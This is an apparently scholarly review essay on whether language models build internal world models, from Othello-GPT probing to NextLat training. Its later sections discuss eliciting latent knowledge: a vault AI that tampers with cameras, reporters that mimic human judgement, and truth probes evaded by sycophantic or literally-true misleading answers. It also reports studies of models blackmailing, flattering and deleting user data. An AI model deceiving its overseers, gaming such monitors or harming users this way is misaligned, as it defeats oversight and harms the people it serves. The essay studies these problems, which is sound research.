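The highest grade of understanding can appear suddenly. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and then, much later in training, begins to get new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at about the same time. By these standards, Othello-GPT tracks a changing state but probably lacks a principled understanding of how discs flip. Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that one model can combine all these mechanisms with shallow heuristics, so its grade may differ from task to task.

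Beckmann and Queloz cite an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet as part of their evidence for conceptual understanding. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the model's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz infer that the model exploits the feature. The result does show that the feature affects the model's output, but Williams's second requirement concerns success, and this edit made the model's answers worse at a level of activation that never occurs naturally. It would be better evidence if switching the feature off left the model unable to answer questions about the bridge.

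### A mirror of nature or a map for action

These accounts do not settle how much of the world a good model should capture. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, capable networks converge on the same representations because they all approximate one reality, so differences between them mostly reflect incomplete learning. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) defends a pragmatist alternative, in which a representation should capture the differences that matter for a system's goals. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is, not the position of every particle. On this view, a bat and a bee represent different features of the same meadow without either being more correct.

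Part of this disagreement is empirical. Bosch and colleagues argue that the differences between species, people and networks are systematic, whereas they would be mainly random errors if all these systems were converging on one ideal. For example, most conventionally trained vision networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. But even if everyone agreed on where systems differ, that wouldn't show that a representation suited to one purpose is defective.

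The pragmatist also has to specify whose purposes count. The taxi network trained on shortest routes had a poor map of the streets, which was good enough for its training task but not for a passenger facing a road closure. If a language model is a tool, as Goddu and colleagues maintain, it should be judged by its users' needs, which may go well beyond what its training rewarded.

### What would remain in dispute

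Suppose researchers had run every experiment on a language model and agreed on all the results.

| Question | Would the results settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the model exploit a match with real geography, or only with word statistics? | Yes, where the two differ enough to edit separately |
| Can it predict what an action would change? | Yes |
| Does it have beliefs? | Partly. They would show how stable its answers are, but not how stable a belief has to be |
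| Do local rules that together cover every case amount to understanding the principle? | No, unless the two sides first agree on what understanding requires |
| Can something without aims of its own know anything? | No |

In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea discusses the philosopher Sarah Fisher's point that language models don't seem to have a cognitive map of space. Researchers could settle whether a given model has such a map by editing a city's position in its activations.

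Probes and edits cannot test whether training history determines what a network's states represent. If two networks had identical parameters, but one had been trained to give true answers and the other assembled by chance, every probe and edit would give the same result on both. On the view that selection determines content, only the trained network's states could be about Poland, or wrong about it. Someone who thinks content depends on what a system can do now would treat the two networks alike.

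## How the dispute has influenced research priorities

Neel Nanda urged other researchers to study Othello-GPT because he wanted somewhere to practise reverse-engineering transformers. His reanalysis of the network strengthened the case that it has a world model, but he wrote in a series of forum posts in 2023 that he already believed next-token prediction could produce world models. He also doubted that the details of an Othello network would reveal much about whether large language models have them.

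Very small networks, such as ones that only add numbers, are easy to analyze, but findings about them may not carry over to language models, which are the real target and much harder to understand. Nanda thought Othello-GPT was a good compromise. It is a transformer that predicts tokens, researchers always know the right answer, and its eight layers have to compute something that a programmer would work out one move at a time.

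Othello-GPT was especially convenient to study because it encodes the board linearly. Earlier studies had mostly traced circuits, groups of components that carry out one computation, from input to output. In Othello-GPT, researchers could study the circuits that compute the board separately from the ones that use it. Nanda also hoped to use the network to learn what single neurons do and to test predictions about superposition that came from much simpler networks.

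He guessed that language models form world models only where these improve prediction enough to justify the capacity they use. The representation of the Othello board seemed to take up about 128 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions. In chess, by contrast, a network can often locate a piece just by looking up its last move.

Nanda's students found the local rules in single neurons, so his interest in circuits led to some of the main evidence against a compact world model.

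### Board games as an answer key

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders to split activations into features, as in the maze study, hope each feature will match something they can name, such as a knight on f3. With ordinary language, however, nobody has a list of the features a good autoencoder should find.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used chess and Othello because the board supplies such a list. They relied on the earlier probing studies for the assumption that the networks represent the board. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them with a standard measure that combines precision $P$, the share of a feature's activations that are correct, and recall $R$, the share of cases it catches:

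$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The coverage score takes the F1 score of the best single feature for each fact about the board and averages these scores. The reconstruction score combines features, counting a piece as present if any feature that is at least 95 per cent precise for that piece is active. Suppose three features have no false positives, but each detects a knight on f3 in a different third of the positions that have one. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of ⅓, so its F1 score is 2 × 1 × ⅓ ÷ 1⅓ = 0.5. Coverage for this fact is therefore 0.5, but reconstruction is 1 because the three features together detect every knight on f3.

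| Method | Chess: coverage / reconstruction | Othello: coverage / reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 / 0.01 | 0.27 / 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

The autoencoders recovered most of the board without labels, but less of it than the probes trained with labels. The low coverage suggests that many features represent combinations of pieces. One chess feature detected a rook's threat to another piece wherever the two stood, which hints at the abstraction that Mitchell found missing in Othello-GPT. But this example shows only what the feature responds to, and the network could still compute the feature with many local rules.

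Doubling an autoencoder's size improved its scores on the new benchmark but made no difference on the older measures. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's list of facts reflects their own idea of what matters in a game.

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses Othello networks "solely for conceptual verification", with language models as the eventual target. It reports that some layers of these networks needed nearly 128 active features to describe 128 numbers, whereas an earlier study of a language model typically needed 10 to 20 to describe 512. An autoencoder that suits Othello may therefore be a poor choice for text.

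Othello-GPT was still a test case in November 2026, when *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight kinds of autoencoder on it. The paper cites work by critics, the consistency tests by Vafa's group, as a reason to study how a network represents rules as well as states. Cao and colleagues built a detector for illegal moves that needs no labelled examples of them. It measures the distance between the network's activations at one move and the next. If these distances become unusually small from a certain move onwards, it flags that move as illegal.

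The detector ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68 per cent of the time, or about 75 per cent with the best autoencoder. These results are modest, since guessing would give 50 per cent. In random games all legal moves are equally likely, so the network should assign lower probabilities only to illegal ones. The detector may therefore be responding to unfamiliar input rather than to a broken rule.

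### Evaluation

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held a one-day workshop on the dispute in Vancouver in July 2025. The programme, ICML's *Assessing World Models*, lists organisers from both sides, including Kenneth Li, who had built Othello-GPT, and Keyon Vafa and Peter Chang, who had just published the orbit study. Another organiser, Michael Lepori, later led the study of grids that language models encode but fail to use. ICML's *Panel Discussion* (2025) included Jacob Andreas and taxi study co-author Jon Kleinberg.

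In its announcement, ICML (2025) asked how to evaluate whether generative models "have understood the real world", and stated that computer science had no unified framework for doing so. Its *call for papers* (2025) invited work from interpretability, cognitive science, philosophy and other fields, but excluded papers that used existing metrics to build more coherent world models without questioning those metrics or proposing new ones. The organisers evidently didn't want researchers to compete for higher scores on tests that nobody had validated.

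In the same month, Li and colleagues published their definition of a world model and explicitly contrasted it with behavioural tests like those of Vafa's group. They hoped experimenters would use the definition's conditions as a checklist. A workshop at NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference, also listed the question of whether language models inherently possess internal world models.

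In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues proposed that researchers study the separate abilities that make up a network's world modelling instead of asking whether it has a world model. As a demonstration, they followed a smaller taxi network through training. The network learned which turns were legal and which way the destination lay before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. It seems to have first grouped intersections by their legal turns, then separated them within each group.

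Judging only the finished network would not have revealed this sequence. It is too early to tell whether other researchers will adopt the proposal.

### A critique becomes a training target

The taxi study gave engineers a public dataset and a set of scores to improve. Teoh and colleagues, in work at Microsoft Research, used both to test next-latent prediction, or NextLat. They trace the idea to reinforcement learning, so the taxi study supplied a test for the method and probably some of the motivation, but not the method itself.

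An ordinary transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it has little reason to summarise the past in one place. NextLat adds a small companion network during training. The companion receives the transformer's final activations at one position, $h_t$, and the next token, $x_{t+1}$, and has to predict the transformer's next activations:

$$(h_t, x_{t+1}) \longrightarrow \hat h_{t+1} \approx h_{t+1}$$

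Training penalises errors in predicting the activations as well as errors in predicting the next token. It also penalises differences between the token probabilities computed from the predicted activations and those computed from the real ones.

In the taxi case, the companion receives the latest activations and the next turn, but not the route. If the activations left out the taxi's location, the companion could not predict the transformer's activations at the next corner. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, $h_t$ must contain everything in the history that helps to predict the future. But the theorem does not guarantee a compact world model, because a vector that recorded the whole route would also qualify.

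The table compares their networks, all trained on the random walks. "Effective dimensions" is an estimate of how many dimensions the activations really occupy.

| Training objective | Valid routes | Compression | Effective dimensions | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85.0% |
| Several tokens ahead | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95.0% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95.0% |

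NextLat did best overall, but predicting several tokens ahead worked equally well on detours, so the paper is slightly wrong to say that NextLat beat every alternative on every metric. Longer training probably explains part of the improvement over the original study, where the figure for detours was 74 per cent.

Beckmann and colleagues later compared the internals of two networks of this kind, one trained with NextLat and one with ordinary training. A probe predicted the next intersection correctly 94.8 per cent of the time in the NextLat network and 81.9 per cent in the other, as one would expect, because the companion has to predict where each turn leads. The behavioural gains were much smaller, at one percentage point on their detour test and about 0.03 on compression.

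Results on other tasks were mixed. In a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1 to 58.7 per cent, but predicting eight tokens ahead did almost as well, at 57.3 per cent. Most strikingly, after training on sequences of 12 shuffles of five objects, the companion network tracked sequences of 36 with over 95 per cent accuracy, which the transformer could not do. The companion updates its state one step at a time, so the limit on what a fixed number of layers can compute need not apply to it.

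For ordinary language, NextLat's benefit so far is mainly speed. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard tests was 59.21 per cent with the better version of NextLat and 58.82 per cent without it. Text generation was up to 3.3 times as fast, because the companion model could draft several tokens for the main model to check.

### Companies that build explicit world models

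According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), Yann LeCun objects to relying on language models because he thinks they lack grounding, planning and interaction with the physical world. He left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes him as saying that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

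The article also describes Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and a smaller company, Overworld, which builds video-game worlds that adapt as a character moves through them. Overworld's founder, Louis Castricato, gave up his studies at Brown University after deciding that fundamental research on language models was over and "now it's just applications". Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug.

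These are reasons to build systems for robots, video and games, and they would still apply even if probes found an accurate map in every language model. LeCun also set out his alternative in 2022, two years before the taxi study. The idea that the dispute over internal world models moved money towards these companies is therefore conjecture.

Some researchers treat the investment as evidence. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), regards LeCun's company and projects at Google DeepMind and NVIDIA as signs of "an emerging consensus" about the next frontier. But investment only shows what people expect to be valuable, which doesn't establish what language models contain. The survey's introduction also asserts, without a citation, that language models generally lack persistent representations of the state of the world. That claim is too sweeping, given the 2026 experiments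 with families described in a prompt.

The influence is clearer in a few academic papers. *Three-in-One World Model* (2026), a marketing paper, reviews the Othello findings and the criticism of language models, then cites the criticism as a reason to build explicit world models. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) has a broad title, but its experiment used one simplified environment, and its limitations section calls the result "an illustrative case study". Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, treats language models as a special case of world models and asks whether transformers can be extended to continuous states or need to be replaced.

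### Different habits, different speeds

Nanda did most of his reanalysis in about 20 hours over a long weekend and posted it with its weaknesses marked. He considered his edits to the board the least convincing part, because he had tried only a few cases. In the comments, readers disputed some of his wording and corrected a layer number. He and two co-authors then tested the edits systematically for a workshop paper. By October 2023, Hazineh and colleagues were building on the original blog post in their own paper.

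Other replies took longer.

| Finding | Year | Reply based on new experiments | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT encodes the board nonlinearly | 2022 | Nanda: the encoding is linear | 2023 |
| Llama-2 contains a map and a timeline | 2023 | Barenholtz: static embeddings contain much of both | 2026 |
| Taxi networks have incoherent maps | 2024 | Beckmann and colleagues: one of them has an accurate map | 2026 |
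| Predicting orbits doesn't teach Newton's laws | 2025 | Liu and colleagues, Internò and colleagues: the encoding or the test is at fault | 2026 |

Nanda credited his speed partly to Li's group, which had released its network, data and code. Othello-GPT's small size probably helped too. The taxi network that Beckmann's group analyzed has about 60 times as many parameters.

Machine-learning researchers tend to answer a criticism with a new measurement or a training method that improves the score. Cognitive scientists and philosophers more often challenge the terms, as Goddu and colleagues did in their journal reply about knowledge. *Beyond World Models*, by Gupta and Pruthi, takes the same approach for a machine-learning audience in the 2026 proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. It uses cases from the philosophy of science to argue that world models are an inadequate standard for human-like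 understanding, but it does not deny that AI models could have such understanding.

*Asymmetric Communication* goes further, arguing that LeCun and his opponents share a mistake that is "not empirical but conceptual". It claims that a world model has significance only through human interpretation, so making the model richer never brings a system closer to meaning. An experimenter who accepted this would have no reason to expect that probing or editing a model could settle whether it understands.

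### Findings that travel without their replies

Papers often cite both sides of the dispute without their replies to each other. Teoh and colleagues summarise the debate in one sentence, citing Othello-GPT and the Llama-2 map as evidence of emergent understanding and the two studies by Vafa's group as evidence of incoherence. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* gives a similar list in its review of earlier work. Neither passage mentions the comparisons with word statistics, although researchers had been extracting maps from word counts since at least 2009. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites Othello-GPT as evidence that world representations emerge in language models trained on game sequences.

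A citation can also change what a finding seems to show. Cao and colleagues cite the students' forum report, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", for "a circuit for the flanking rule" (the rule that a move must trap opposing discs). But the students' best guess was that the network relies on many separate local rules.

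## What alignment arguments assume about internal world models

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, hope to check a model's answers against the information in its activations. Others argue that a system with an accurate internal model of the world will plan better, and so could do more harm if it has the wrong goals. These two ideas need different kinds of evidence, and a probe that recovers the board state from Othello-GPT's activations provides only part of it.

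### Hidden knowledge and the diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows, including things people can't check. Their example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a building called the SmartVault.

1. A predictor receives camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
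2. Another model learns to predict how people would judge that footage.
3. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people would judge favourably, and carries them out.

Some actions, such as tampering with the camera or swapping the diamond for a fake, would produce good footage. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so its internal computation seems to contain information that people watching the footage don't have. Christiano and colleagues would add a reporter, a component that uses this computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases where people know the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder ones.

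Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers to the question about the diamond.

| What the camera shows | What really happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
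|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on the pedestal | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond on the pedestal | The diamond is gone | No | Yes |

One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, because the direct translator distinguishes cases that look identical on camera. But a reporter could also earn that reward by adding random variation to its answers.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved that perfect feedback would not solve the problem. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label in the training data is right, but the engineer would miss subtler bugs. A model that judges whether the code is correct then earns the same reward as a model that predicts the engineer's verdict, so training may produce either one unless something else about the training method favors one.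 If the engineer instead makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, only the model that copies the engineer gets the best possible score.

The theorem covers training that depends only on a model's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals. It also assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, names the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Othello-GPT is a small example, since linear probes could barely recover its board state until researchers replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". They could find the right labels because they knew the game, an advantage nobody would have with a system that understood its subject better than any person.

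The vault argument requires the predictor to represent the tampering itself and to use that representation to predict the footage. Showing this requires a causal test as well as decoding. The representation must also stay accurate in situations that people can't check, which requires evidence of transfer. If the predictor had only learned that certain actions usually precede footage of a diamond, it would contain nothing about tampering for a reporter to translate. Christiano and colleagues accept that real models will be messy and may rely on simple heuristics. They still study a predictor with a tidy internal model because a good training method should at least work in that case, and they suspect that messiness would make honest reporting harder.

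### Searching for truth without labels

If a model represents which statements are true, a probe might reveal when its output is false. People can't label the statements needed to train such a probe when only the model represents whether they are true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for a representation of truth without using labels, relying on the logical constraint that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

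Their method feeds the model pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe assigns a probability to each, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training reduces the loss

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. According to *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), the probes were often over 80 per cent accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers.

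However, many features other than truth have the same structure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could output $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ when a question contains the letter "z", and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, although the probe doesn't track truth.

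This also happened in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts about film reviews, the probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of them identified the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. A probe that predicts Alice's opinion resembles the human simulator in the vault example. The researchers note that the probes may have only detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

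### Truth probes with labels

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, a co-author of the Llama-2 map study, instead used labelled statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), all of them simple factual claims such as "The city of Paris is in France." Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), credit them with showing that a linear direction for truth carries over between topics and sentence structures, at places in the network that affect its output.

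Testing a probe only on simple facts can hide what it has learned, as Levinstein and Herrmann showed using negations. The probe they rebuilt from earlier work classified scientific statements with 81 to 83 per cent accuracy, but negated versions with only 37 to 41 per cent. Accuracy on the negations rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent when the training data included the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies. A map probe can succeed in a similarly superficial way by recognising only countries.

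A probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about stocks. The investor can make accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs. A probe can likewise turn a model's activations into correct answers that play no part in what the model does.

Poulis and colleagues have since explained part of why truth probes fail on negated statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on positive statements at the early layers gets nearly every negated statement backwards, while the same kind of probe at the middle layers works on both. The early layers mostly reflect whether a sentence contains a negation, so some past failures may have come from probing the wrong layer. For arithmetic and claims that require counting, probes can decode truth only at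 later layers.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of statements on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes transferred well between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed almost entirely on what the researchers call sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They scored about 0.55 there, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of these cases may not be lies, because a model that changes its answer after a mathematician disagrees could be deferring to evidence. Training one probe on every kind of statement restored good performance, so a broadly useful direction exists. But moving the activations along it slightly worsened the model's answers, while directions specific to one kind of statement improved them. The general direction therefore passes the decoding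 test, but its causal role is doubtful.

Recent baselines also weaken the idea that probes detect knowledge private to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On standard tests, probes trained on a different model's activations did about as well as probes trained on the model's own. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. In that case, a probe may succeed by recognising easy questions, much as a probe can locate cities from static word vectors.

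Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that some false answers produce activations much like those of true ones, and concluded that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. By contrast, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported that a direction computed from fifty examples chose the right answer to questions about common misconceptions 72 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 29 to 40 per cent for the models' own probabilities. A search index now lists their paper as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so they may have changed their conclusion.

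Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because it is possible to mislead without saying anything false. For example, someone who stole money yesterday can truthfully say, "I took nothing today." Berger (2026) showed in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably mislead in this way.

Probes can be useful even if they don't establish what a model believes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that using a model's internal states to decide how to handle each question cut generated text by 30 to 47 per cent with no loss of accuracy. This use only requires that the probe predict something useful on the questions it is applied to.

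### From representation to planning

In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), Samuel Bowman listed evidence, including the Othello result, that language models often seem to learn and use representations of the outside world. He argued that more accurate and usable internal models would probably let future systems take on open-ended tasks by making and carrying out new plans. This matters for safety because a system that can plan in unfamiliar situations may reach a goal in ways its developers did not foresee.

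An argument that moves from representation to planning needs evidence that the model can predict the effects of its actions. Othello-GPT represents the current board, but nobody has shown that it plays out future moves. Bowman's forecast has still held up well. Agents now complete research calculations that would take an expert about a day, though this doesn't show how much their success depends on an internal world model.

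In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and three colleagues proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices reveal the probabilities that govern its environment.

Suppose a door opens 70 per cent of the time when pushed. The agent will push it ten times, and must first bet on whether it will open at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. For $k=6$, the better bet is "more than 6", which has a 65 per cent chance of winning. For $k=7$, it is "at most 7", which has a 62 per cent chance. An observer who sees the agent switch bets between $k=6$ and $k=7$ can infer that the door opens roughly 70 per cent of the time. Longer goals and a more reliable agent make such estimates more precise.

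The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent sees the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent must also come reasonably close to the best possible performance on every goal up to a certain length. Agents that pursue only immediate results need not reveal a world model. Deployed language models see only part of their surroundings and fail at some tasks unpredictably, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

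The result also implies little about a network's internals. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and state would satisfy it, although Li and colleagues would not count such a table as containing a world model. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will find anything readable, or that the agent consults a model when it acts. It also doesn't determine what the agent will pursue outside training. Friedl and colleagues make this point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt, which treats the agent's goal as given. Two agents could know the same facts and behave alike in training, then pursue different goals elsewhere.

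### If the sceptics are right

A system made mostly of heuristics might seem less dangerous, because it would be worse at carrying out long plans in new situations. But its failures would also be harder to anticipate. The taxi network trained on shortest routes, for example, failed on most rides with frequent detours, and its ordinary results gave no sign of this weakness.

Many harms don't require a coherent world model. A system without one can still write a fraudulent email that fools its reader or issue a faulty command that deletes a company's files. A large enough collection of heuristics might also do skilled work in many fields, so the absence of a compact model is not evidence of low capability. But that absence would leave much less to read out under the vault proposal, because a patchwork of rules may contain no single answer about where the diamond is.

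A system can also have a world model that leaves out what matters for safety. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey systems built to predict the results of actions. They point out that an internal state may contain enough information to do a task but not enough to choose safe actions. A cleaning robot could cover a floor well while treating a sleeping cat and a cushion as the same kind of obstacle. Training on the task alone does little to teach such a system the difference.

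### If the sceptics are wrong

If language models build rich internal models, they may represent their own situation more accurately than their answers suggest. For example, a model might represent that it is being tested or that a user wants a particular answer. Ying and colleagues provide limited evidence that models represent what a user wants to hear, because a probe trained on suitable examples could detect when a model had abandoned its answer to please the user.

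Their comparison of models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants is more troubling. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat version. This training may therefore make sycophantic lying harder to detect with a general truth probe, even if the relevant information is still in the model.

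Networks don't always make good use of what they represent, as with the taxi network that had an accurate map and the language models that encoded grids. But solved examples in the prompt can help them use it, so a representation that seems unused during a safety test might affect the model's behaviour later, under a different prompt.

Claims that a model recognises tests need the same controls as claims about internal maps. Test prompts often have a distinctive style, and a probe might separate them from real requests by wording alone. Better evidence would come from editing the activations so that the model represents a test as a real request, then checking whether its behaviour changes in ways the edit did not specify.

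### Emotion, pain and welfare

Researchers also discuss decoded emotions and pain in relation to AI welfare. An argument from these findings that people owe AI systems a duty of care needs three premises: that the activations distinguish pain or emotion from similar things, that this distinction affects what the model does, and that the model feels something as a result.

Barenholtz found that static word vectors reproduce much of the evidence for the first premise, so accurate decoding supports that premise less than it seems to. This finding has no bearing on the second premise. Sofroniew and colleagues reported that emotion representations influenced how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail or flattery. Tagliabue and colleagues reported that models steered along a pain direction chose actions that deleted a user's photos or the models' own weights.

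None of the tests in this dispute establishes the third premise. Representing what a character feels would help a model write stories, and a model could do so without feeling the emotion itself, as a novelist does. This resembles the problem with Alice, since a direction found in stories may represent anyone's emotion. Researchers could test whether a model represents its own situation differently from a character's, but a difference would not show that the model feels anything.

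### What to report when reading a model's internal states

Suppose a company says its model is safe to deploy because a probe found no sign of deception. Even if the probe scored well on examples like those used to train it, that would not be enough to support the company's claim.

- *Baseline:* The company should report how well the same probe does on static word vectors, on a network with random parameters and on another model's activations. It should also compare the probe with simply asking the model. If these methods do equally well, the probe has not shown that it reads anything particular to this model's internal state.
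- *Causal test:* Researchers should edit the decoded state and report how the model's behaviour changes, including consequences that the edit did not directly specify. Random edits of the same size should have much less effect. Otherwise the probe may be reading a leftover copy, or a feature that the model doesn't use.
- *Test out of distribution:* The probe should face kinds of deception that were absent from its training, such as misleading true statements, as well as new topics and prompts. The company should choose the layer and the alarm threshold before seeing the results.

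In a real deployment, nobody can label the hardest cases, because they are the ones where people would be fooled. Researchers can imitate these cases with questions whose answers they know. They could train a probe on code that a junior engineer labels correctly, then test it on code with bugs that only a senior engineer can find. If the probe agrees with the junior engineer about the buggy code, it has probably learned to predict human judgement, and it would also miss the theft of the diamond.
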